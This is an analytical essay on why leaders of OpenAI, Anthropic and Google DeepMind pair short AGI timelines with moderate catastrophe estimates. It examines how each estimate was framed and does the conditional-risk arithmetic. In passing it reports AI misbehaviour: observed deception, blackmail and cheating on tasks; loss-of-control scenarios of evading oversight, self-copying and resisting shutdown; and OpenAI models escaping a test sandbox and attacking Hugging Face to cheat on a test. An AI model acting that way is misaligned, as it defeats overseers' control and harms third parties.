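# Why AI lab leaders who expect AGI within years give moderate estimates of catastrophe

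## What do an AGI forecast and a catastrophe estimate each claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and their leaders say it may arrive within a few years. They also warn that AI could do irreversible harm to humanity, including extinction. Yet most of the odds they give for such an outcome are 25% or lower, and some leaders decline to give any.

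An AGI forecast is a claim about what machines will be able to do and when. A catastrophe estimate is a claim about what will happen to people once those machines exist, so it also depends on how carefully companies test them, who gets to use them, and how governments respond.

### The laboratories and their leaders

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jack Clark founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* lists the debate over AI's dangers among the reasons they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, are two of the three people who founded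 DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

All six work for companies that sell the technology, and critics draw opposite conclusions from that. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying the power of what they are building. The L.A. Times reports that some cynics suspect the companies of advertising the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors.

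### What counts as AGI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI in nearly the words used above but warns that definitions vary by source. It cites a 1997 definition, from writing on international security, that covered systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system might beat most people on every written test and still be unable to complete a month's work without supervision. It would then be smarter than humans in one sense but not yet AGI under the Charter.

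Google DeepMind prefers to define AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. Its researchers published *Levels of AGI* in 2023, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. "Emerging" AGI performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, and on this account the systems of about 2024 had got no further. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Breadth counts separately from skill, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a virtuoso only at Go.

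DeepMind's framework also treats autonomy differently from OpenAI's definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), DeepMind's researchers grade autonomy on a separate axis, as a feature of how people and the system work together, and do not require it for any level. A highly capable system that acts only when asked could therefore count as Expert AGI under DeepMind's framework but not as AGI under OpenAI's definition. The same paper finds the percentiles underspecified and notes that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the lab that wrote the framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, so two people who agree on the levels may still disagree about which one a system has reached.

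Amodei avoids the term "AGI" because he finds that it and "superintelligence" carry too much science fiction and hype. He writes instead of "powerful AI", a term he introduced in 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI could do. Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* objects that his description will itself sound like science fiction to almost everyone outside the field. His companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in full in January 2026. It defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a system can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Its owner can run millions of copies at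 roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A "country of geniuses" is a much higher standard than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. An AI that did most jobs somewhat better than the average employee would meet the Charter's definition but fall well short of the higher standard.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the ablest people, at or beyond the top level of Google DeepMind's scale. Many people in the field expect it to follow AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. Amodei wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic. If the loop runs fast, superintelligence could arrive soon after AGI. This matters for interpreting forecasts and risk estimates, because a person may give a date for AGI but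 have superintelligence in mind when estimating the danger.

A forecaster's AGI date can shift by years depending on the definition, even if her view of the technology stays the same. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, described an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI much as the Charter does but also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Suppose a forecaster expects that in 2028 a system will outperform people at most economically valuable work. Her AGI date would be 2028 under the Charter, but it might fall well into the 2030s under the contract because of the required returns.

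### How AI could cause a catastrophe

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) sorts experts' worries into two broad paths, in which people either lose control of extremely powerful AI or use it as a weapon.

The first path begins with a failure of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of material and then shape its behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. Amodei likens this process to growing something more than building it. The process can produce misaligned systems, and he lists deception, blackmail and cheating on software tasks among the behaviours that researchers have already seen.

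Misalignment alone need not be a disaster, because people can retrain a misbehaving model or switch it off. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct or stop them. This could happen suddenly, if a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. It could also happen gradually. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people hand over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Scribner cites, found that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control.

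Misuse can happen without misalignment, because the AI does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. Amodei distinguishes between a terrorist who uses AI to make a far deadlier weapon than he could have made alone and a dictator or company that uses it to seize power over everyone else. Aligning AI with the user's wishes doesn't protect against either and may make things worse. Amodei also lists economic disruption and the side effects of very rapid change as risks, and some people count these towards a catastrophe too.

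### What a catastrophe estimate is

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI leads to a disastrous outcome. People in the field call it "p(doom)". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested that attention-seeking might be part of the answer. The term remained a half-joking shorthand among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, began to warn the public.

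The notation makes a catastrophe estimate look more solid than it is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with a calculation by John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his result, but nobody has records of civilisations that built AGI. Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such probabilities are reporting a gut feeling.

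AGI forecasts are somewhat better supported than catastrophe estimates. Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. The trend may break, as he concedes, but it has been measured for a decade, and anyone can compare a forecast with what the next models do. There is no comparable trend from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

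Much also depends on whether an estimate takes the arrival of AGI for granted. One person may mean the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at all, with the possibility that AGI never comes already mixed in. Another may mean the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI has arrived. If AGI is the only source of danger, the two fit together simply:

probability of catastrophe = probability that AGI arrives × conditional risk

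Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, estimated in 2023 that the chance of catastrophe was about 20%. One of his inputs was a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. If catastrophe could happen only in that case, his estimate implies a 40% risk of catastrophe once AI reaches human level. Under the same assumption, an overall estimate of 20% from someone who is 95% sure of AGI within the period implies a risk of only about 21%. Lab leaders are much closer to 95% sure than to 50%, so doubt about whether AGI will come can explain little of why their catastrophe estimates are moderate.

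Either number also includes a guess about how people will behave. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature, when effective worldwide regulation might make it a lot lower than if nobody did anything. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

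### The puzzle

The argument for alarm about near-term AGI is that preparation lowers the risk, and the sooner AGI comes, the less preparation will be done. Researchers need time to work out alignment, outside experts to test systems, and legislatures to pass laws. It seems to follow that the people who expect AGI soonest should be the most alarmed.

The laboratories accept much of this. In its Charter, OpenAI worried about a competitive race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses.

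Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei strongly believes the country of geniuses is a year or two away, but insists he is optimistic, provided that AI leaders and governments are candid and take the threats more seriously. In the essay behind that report, Amodei imagines a national security official describing such a country as perhaps the most serious threat ever. A few lines later, Amodei judges that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

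The lab leaders' estimates are moderate only relative to the range of opinion. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The leaders' figures fall between the two, but a one-in-ten chance of a crash would be far too high for an airline. The puzzle is why people who expect AGI so soon do not give much higher figures.

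A short timeline leaves fewer years to make AI safe, so the leaders' moderate estimates of catastrophe must rest on other premises, mainly three. The first is that developers can release AI in steps of rising capability, so that people see and correct its failures before the next step. The second is that researchers can find and fix alignment problems by experimenting on existing models. The third is that the laboratories can control the pace of development and slow it down when safety work falls behind.

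## What have the leaders of the three laboratories said?

The familiar 10–25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is mainly Amodei's. Legg gave a much wider range in 2011, Altman and Hassabis decline to give a number, and Clark and Pachocki have no widely known figure. All six have a commercial interest. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), and OpenAI also plans a public offering.

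In May 2023, four of the six (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg) signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives neither a probability nor a date, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

### Anthropic

Amodei gave an early version of his estimate in July 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI (Fortune, 2023). He guessed that things would go really well, but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He also advised people not to "freak out" about the existential risk, because it was "not going to happen tomorrow". He placed that risk at the end of "the AI exponential", his name for the accelerating growth in what AI can do.

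Amodei's timeline was already short at the time. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is a lower bar than AGI. He gave his better-known range in October 2023 on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast, putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. He counted both failures of the models themselves and their misuse by people, organisations or nations.

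In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic was much less cautious in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

Six months later, on 17 September 2025, Amodei spoke at an Axios summit in Washington. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that Jim VandeHei, the outlet's chief executive, asked him for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios described the question as being about AI destroying humanity, but Amodei did not specify extinction or any other outcome in his answer.

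The 25% figure was already the top of his earlier "10–25%" range, and Axios noted that he had given it before, so the record doesn't support reading the change as growing alarm. But powerful AI was now closer, little more than a year away on Anthropic's forecast.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further out. As evidence of the pace, he cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest large model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of AI builds the next on its own, "may be only 1–2 years away". Axios quoted the passage in which he imagines the country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027.

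Amodei wrote in that essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to use it. He also said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. He called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, and he objected to thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". These views are compatible with a one-in-four chance of disaster, since a danger can be very large without being inevitable.

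Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved from 2026, in October 2024, to 2027 by January 2026. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei judged that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a small error for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is as long as the entire wait when a forecast puts powerful AI one or two years away.

In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, released on 17 June 2026, Emily Chang told Amodei that he had given odds of 10–25% for "civilizational collapse" and asked whether something Anthropic built might be the cause. Amodei said he hoped not, and argued that the company's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. He attributed the danger to the technology itself and to the number of countries and companies able to build it, and said that new companies form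 whenever others leave a gap.

He then compared Anthropic to an airline that might be ten times safer than its rivals and still be unable to promise that no plane would ever crash. He conceded that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, and said Anthropic's goal was to make the probability "much, much lower". In the exchange, Chang states the 10–25% range and Amodei neither repeats nor disputes it, although a summary attached to one transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes him as reaffirming it.

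Elsewhere in the interview he described himself as "increasingly optimistic" that humanity would get through the transition. He estimated that AI was making its own development perhaps 20–30% more productive, up from 10–15% a year earlier. He expects AI's self-improvement to be a continuous process, in which developers must keep asking whether it is time to slow down or add controls. He rejected the idea of a single moment at which AI starts to improve itself and runs out of control.

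By September 2026 Amodei's public language was much more urgent. "We need to slow down," he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and he called the exponential rate of progress a "warning sign". The interview came out the day after he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that the industry deliberately slow its capability gains. According to the profile *Dario Amodei* on CEOInterviews.AI, a site that collects executives' public remarks, he agreed with Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI could pose existential risks.

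The same profile quotes Amodei's shortest forecast, in remarks that appear to come from his briefing to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code or solve a high-school mathematics problem, but that it now wrote most of Anthropic's code and was solving famous open problems. The trend needed to continue for only "one or two years, maybe less" to produce a country of geniuses, he said. He warned of misuse and loss of control but gave no new percentage for either, and during 2026 he objected to putting any single figure on the risk.

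Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that rival executives had accused him of wanting humanity to surrender its free will to machines. In a post on X in November 2026, he called the suggestion absurd. He conceded that it would not be safe to let Claude design its successors alone and that developers might have to limit recursive self-improvement, but he did not say where the limit should lie. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

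The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Clark gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. He therefore left about a 40% chance that it would happen later or never.

Clark's percentages are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but he has written about the danger. In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he likened AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that people should be afraid of it as well as hopeful.

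### OpenAI

Altman used to describe the danger in stronger terms than he does now. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he told investors that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He gave no odds in either remark, and even the greatest threat to humanity can be unlikely if the other threats are less likely.

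His forecasts became bolder over the same period. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. That June, in a post called "The Gentle Singularity", he declared that the takeoff had started. The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses humans and begins to transform the world rapidly. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot do themselves.

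Then, in July 2026, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, compares this with the version that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized in 2005. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, with an unmistakable break after which nobody could foresee technological progress. Altman means a gradual change, in which each new capability soon becomes routine and people remain in control. His remark is therefore hard to test, and it does not establish that any system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

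The podcast appeared days after OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove the singularity had come. The models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman expected superintelligence to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

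Altman gave his clearest answer on extinction within a week of that podcast, when a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill on 30 July and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *Sam Altman on A.I.'s Future*, he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. He said anyone willing to give one must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

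Without a range, "very low" could mean a 5% chance to one person and one in ten thousand to another, and the two would disagree greatly about how much caution is justified. The answer also covered only the death of everyone. In the same conversation, Altman called the concentration of wealth and power one of his greatest concerns, and that could become disastrous even if most people survived.

Altman took a stricter line on 11 September 2026, two days after Coxon's accusation that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives made the news. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that he said no gamble with humanity is OK. He told her he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also said the safety concerns made this a bad time for OpenAI's public offering, and ruled one out before 2027.

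That position is hard to reconcile with his answer in July. If the odds of extinction are very low but above zero, building the technology is a gamble with humanity, though perhaps a small one. Altman must think either that some risk is small enough not to count or that OpenAI can remove it before going further. He would have to give a number, or a threshold at which he would stop, to show how much risk he accepts.

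On 16 November, according to Tahiti Infos, Altman described a bad outcome short of extinction. People would be offered a cure for cancer in exchange for living like a Labrador, pampered by machines but with no control over their future. He thought this would make a terrible sales pitch. The odds he gave on Capitol Hill would not include a future in which AI kept everyone healthy but made every important decision, yet he evidently considers that future unacceptable.

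Pachocki, who directs OpenAI's research, has made fewer public statements. In October 2025, when OpenAI announced its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, he said superintelligence might be less than a decade away. In September 2026 he published an essay urging "extreme caution". The phrase indicates how he thinks OpenAI should act, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

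### Google DeepMind

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. He used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring a system to match the full range of the human brain's cognitive abilities. He refused to give a p(doom), saying that a number would imply a precision that nobody has. He did say that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

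He has also estimated that AGI will arrive around 2030, give or take a year. This sounds much narrower than the estimate he gave Fridman, which left an even chance that AGI arrives after 2030, possibly long after. The difference affects any inference about how much time he thinks remains for safety work.

Legg has expected AGI around 2028 since about 2009, and has kept to one forecast for longer than anyone else in the group. In a 2011 written interview on LessWrong with Alexander Kruel, a blogger who asked many AI researchers the same questions, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

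Kruel also asked Legg about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI. Legg replied that it depended heavily on the period, since he thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would play a part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

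The top of Legg's range is ten times the bottom, and the range includes all of Amodei's 10–25%. It is also an estimate of conditional risk. Legg made it before the deep-learning methods behind today's systems became dominant in the field, so it is weak evidence of what he believes now.

He has been more consistent about the date. He repeated his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 in 2023, and again in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's own podcast, where he applied it to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. Hassabis uses a more demanding definition of AGI, so the two-year gap between their forecasts may reflect their definitions more than any disagreement about the technology.

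### The statements side by side

The table pairs each forecast with the same person's nearest statement about risk. Where the two come from different occasions, the date column gives both dates.

| Leader | Date | Forecast | Statement about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August and October 2023 | A model that can pass for a generally well-educated person in two or three years | 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
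| Amodei | March and September 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic's forecast) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI in as little as 1–2 years, possibly much later | "Our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully |
| Amodei | September 2026 | A country of geniuses in "one or two years, maybe less" | "We need to slow down"; no new number |
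| Clark | May 2026 and October 2025 | AI builds its successor without people: about 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Fear is appropriate; no number |
| Altman | July 2026 | "In the singularity" already | Odds of extinction "very low"; refuses a number or range |
| Pachocki | October 2025 and September 2026 | Superintelligence possibly less than a decade away | "Extreme caution" |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | "Definitely non-zero"; refuses a number |
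| Legg | 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI |

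## Do the stated figures measure the same thing?

A probability estimate applies to a particular event, over a particular period, under conditions the speaker assumes. The lab leaders' figures differ in all three, and most leave at least one unstated, so a leader who gives a higher figure isn't necessarily more worried.

### Event, period and condition

Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a vague outcome, and journalists described it in three ways. Axios wrote in its report of AI destroying humanity, but in a post on X it said VandeHei had asked about the chance that AI "ends in disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks.

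Some evidence supports the broadest reading. In the same interview, Amodei warned that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach double digits. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) again listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks. But his answer to VandeHei doesn't settle whether mass unemployment alone would count as things going "really, really badly".

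This matters because a broad category can include outcomes other than extinction. A 25% chance of a very bad future limits the chance of extinction to at most 25% but sets no minimum. If one in five of Amodei's bad futures ended with everyone dead, his figure would include a 5% chance of extinction. Some people would call that "very low", the phrase Altman used for the odds of AI wiping out humanity. The two men could therefore agree on the chance of extinction even though their statements sound far apart.

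Altman also uses a broad category of bad outcomes. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named two ways AI progress could "go very badly". People could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. Altman described a "narrow middle path" between these outcomes but gave no odds of staying on it.

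The figures also need a deadline. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, proposed fixing vague predictions by tying them to something objective, setting a date and waiting (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Amodei's 25% has no date. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. His number is lower than Amodei's, but it covers a narrower event and a limited period, so he may well be more alarmed than Amodei.

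Small changes of wording can move a deadline by years. Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". The end of the decade was then about four years away, whereas Hubinger was speaking of ten years. A risk that reached 10% in four years and continued at the same rate would reach about 23% in ten. The risk Altman rejected was therefore considerably higher per year than Hubinger's minimum, although both figures were 10%.

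Some forecasts do give dates. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The upper bound is ten times higher for the later date, so quoting either figure without its date would mislead readers.

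The figures also rest on different conditions. Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" was conditional on human-level AI arriving, while Amodei has described his earlier figures as "unconditional probabilities". A condition can also concern what people do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Christiano's overall estimate could be modest even though this forecast sounds close to certain, if he thought that alignment would improve in time.

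| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | None given |
| Hassabis, 2025 | "Non-zero" | p(doom), undefined | None given | None given |
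| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI has arrived |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given |
| AIRO, 2026 | Less than 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2050 | None given |

Hassabis's "non-zero" is compatible with every other estimate in the table because it excludes only a risk of zero. Someone who put the risk at one in a million and someone who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

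### Amodei's fork

In September 2026, Amodei explained why he had stopped giving a single figure, after Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him whether AI could kill humans and how likely that was. According to NDTV, Amodei replied that he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express his view. He still saw "some chance that things will go wrong", though "not all that high". But he now thought that a figure such as 10% made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on which path the future takes. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than the single figure on the wrong ones.

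The right path Amodei describes requires the industry and, to some extent, the world to work together. He warned against straying from it by moving too fast, but also against moving too slowly. In that case, he said, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", and the probability of things going wrong would again be very high.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) returned to the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The danger of losing control, he says, depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but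 claims that the right choices "can make them very small".

A single figure for a forked future is a weighted average:

overall risk = (chance of the good path × risk on it) + (chance of the bad path × risk on it)

Amodei has not published numbers for the two paths. If, for illustration, the risk of catastrophe were 5% on the good path and 45% on the bad one, and the paths were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25%, the same as his 2025 figure. It would fall to 13% if the good path had an 80% chance, and rise to 37% if it had only a 20% chance. These differences come entirely from the forecast of how people will behave, since the technology is equally dangerous in all three cases.

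On these numbers, a person would have to be 87.5% confident of the good path to estimate an overall risk of 10%. Someone who gives a moderate estimate may therefore be placing a lot of trust in companies and governments, even if they talk mostly about the technology.

The same total can also come from different beliefs. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% on the good path and 30% on the bad one. If the two paths are equally likely, the total is again 25%, but good conduct now lowers the risk by ten percentage points rather than forty. Someone deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile needs to know how large that reduction is, and can't work it out from the 25% alone. Amodei is right that giving a separate figure for each path is more informative.

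The overall figure is still needed even if the risk depends on which path is chosen. Amodei tells people to focus on their ability to choose the right path, which is sensible advice for the head of a laboratory or a government. But most people have almost no say in the choice, so the risk they face is the average across the paths, including the chance that others choose badly. Even Amodei controls only one of several frontier companies.

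The argument also depends on the good path being as safe as he claims. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and calls the best standards Anthropic now sets "woefully inadequate". His objection is to the 5% in the arithmetic above. If the risk on the good path were 30%, the overall risk would still be 30% even if everyone were guaranteed to follow that path.

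Another complication is that an estimate of catastrophe, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts by changing how people behave. Pichai thinks humanity will rally as the danger grows, which implies that a frightening estimate makes a good outcome more likely. But Amodei warns that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, so an estimate that leaves people without hope could make a good outcome less likely.

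### Are the numbers worth giving?

Hassabis has dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*. Altman told Fortune he did not know how anyone could make an estimate such as 10%, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026). Hinton also doubts such estimates, but he does give one.

Events also do little to sort good estimates from bad ones. Tetlock advises setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is extinction. Survival is weak evidence too. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes a similar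 point in *AI #194* about warnings that AI could transform the world in 2027. If that doesn't happen, he argues, those who called it possible should lose only a little credibility. He compares them to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 and would have deserved only mild embarrassment if Hillary Clinton had won.

To address this, AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe whether those happen, and the results may reveal something about larger dangers. But a system that is good at predicting costly accidents may still be poor at predicting loss of control, because loss of control could come about in a different way.

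Harford's deeper worry is that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He recalls planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want mainframes or smaller machines such as laptops and games consoles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also urges people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind figures that only look precise. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI and draw on their experience of environmental predictions. They are far more sceptical of AI doom than Amodei is, but give much the same advice about method.

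Anyone who builds the technology must decide whether its risk is acceptable, even if they refuse to estimate it. Altman said that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity by the end of the decade and would not do so, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He also listed "10 or eight or six" and said that companies must act so as not to take "any of those numbers of risk". He could not know that OpenAI had stayed below 10% without some idea of the probability. He has in effect given an upper limit for the risk OpenAI has taken so far and a target below 6% for the future, without explaining how he would check either.

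We can't infer a leader's estimate of the risk from the decision to build, though. Suppose a company's founders believe the risk of catastrophe is 20% if they stay out of the field and 18% if they join it and improve its standards. They could go ahead in good conscience while believing that the technology is extremely dangerous. Amodei defends Anthropic in this way, so his decision to build reflects what he believes about Anthropic's effect on the risk and is compatible with almost any view of the total. Altman can't rely on this defence alone, because he has said that some levels of risk are unacceptable in themselves.

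Hassabis's position also depends on the rough size of the risk. He says that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". But a laboratory that put the risk at one in a million could reasonably spend far less on safety than one that put it at one in ten, and might have no reason to delay a product. Even an honest range as wide as Legg's would be enough to distinguish these cases, because its lower end, 5%, is fifty thousand times one in a million.

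## How much of an estimate can depend on when AGI arrives?

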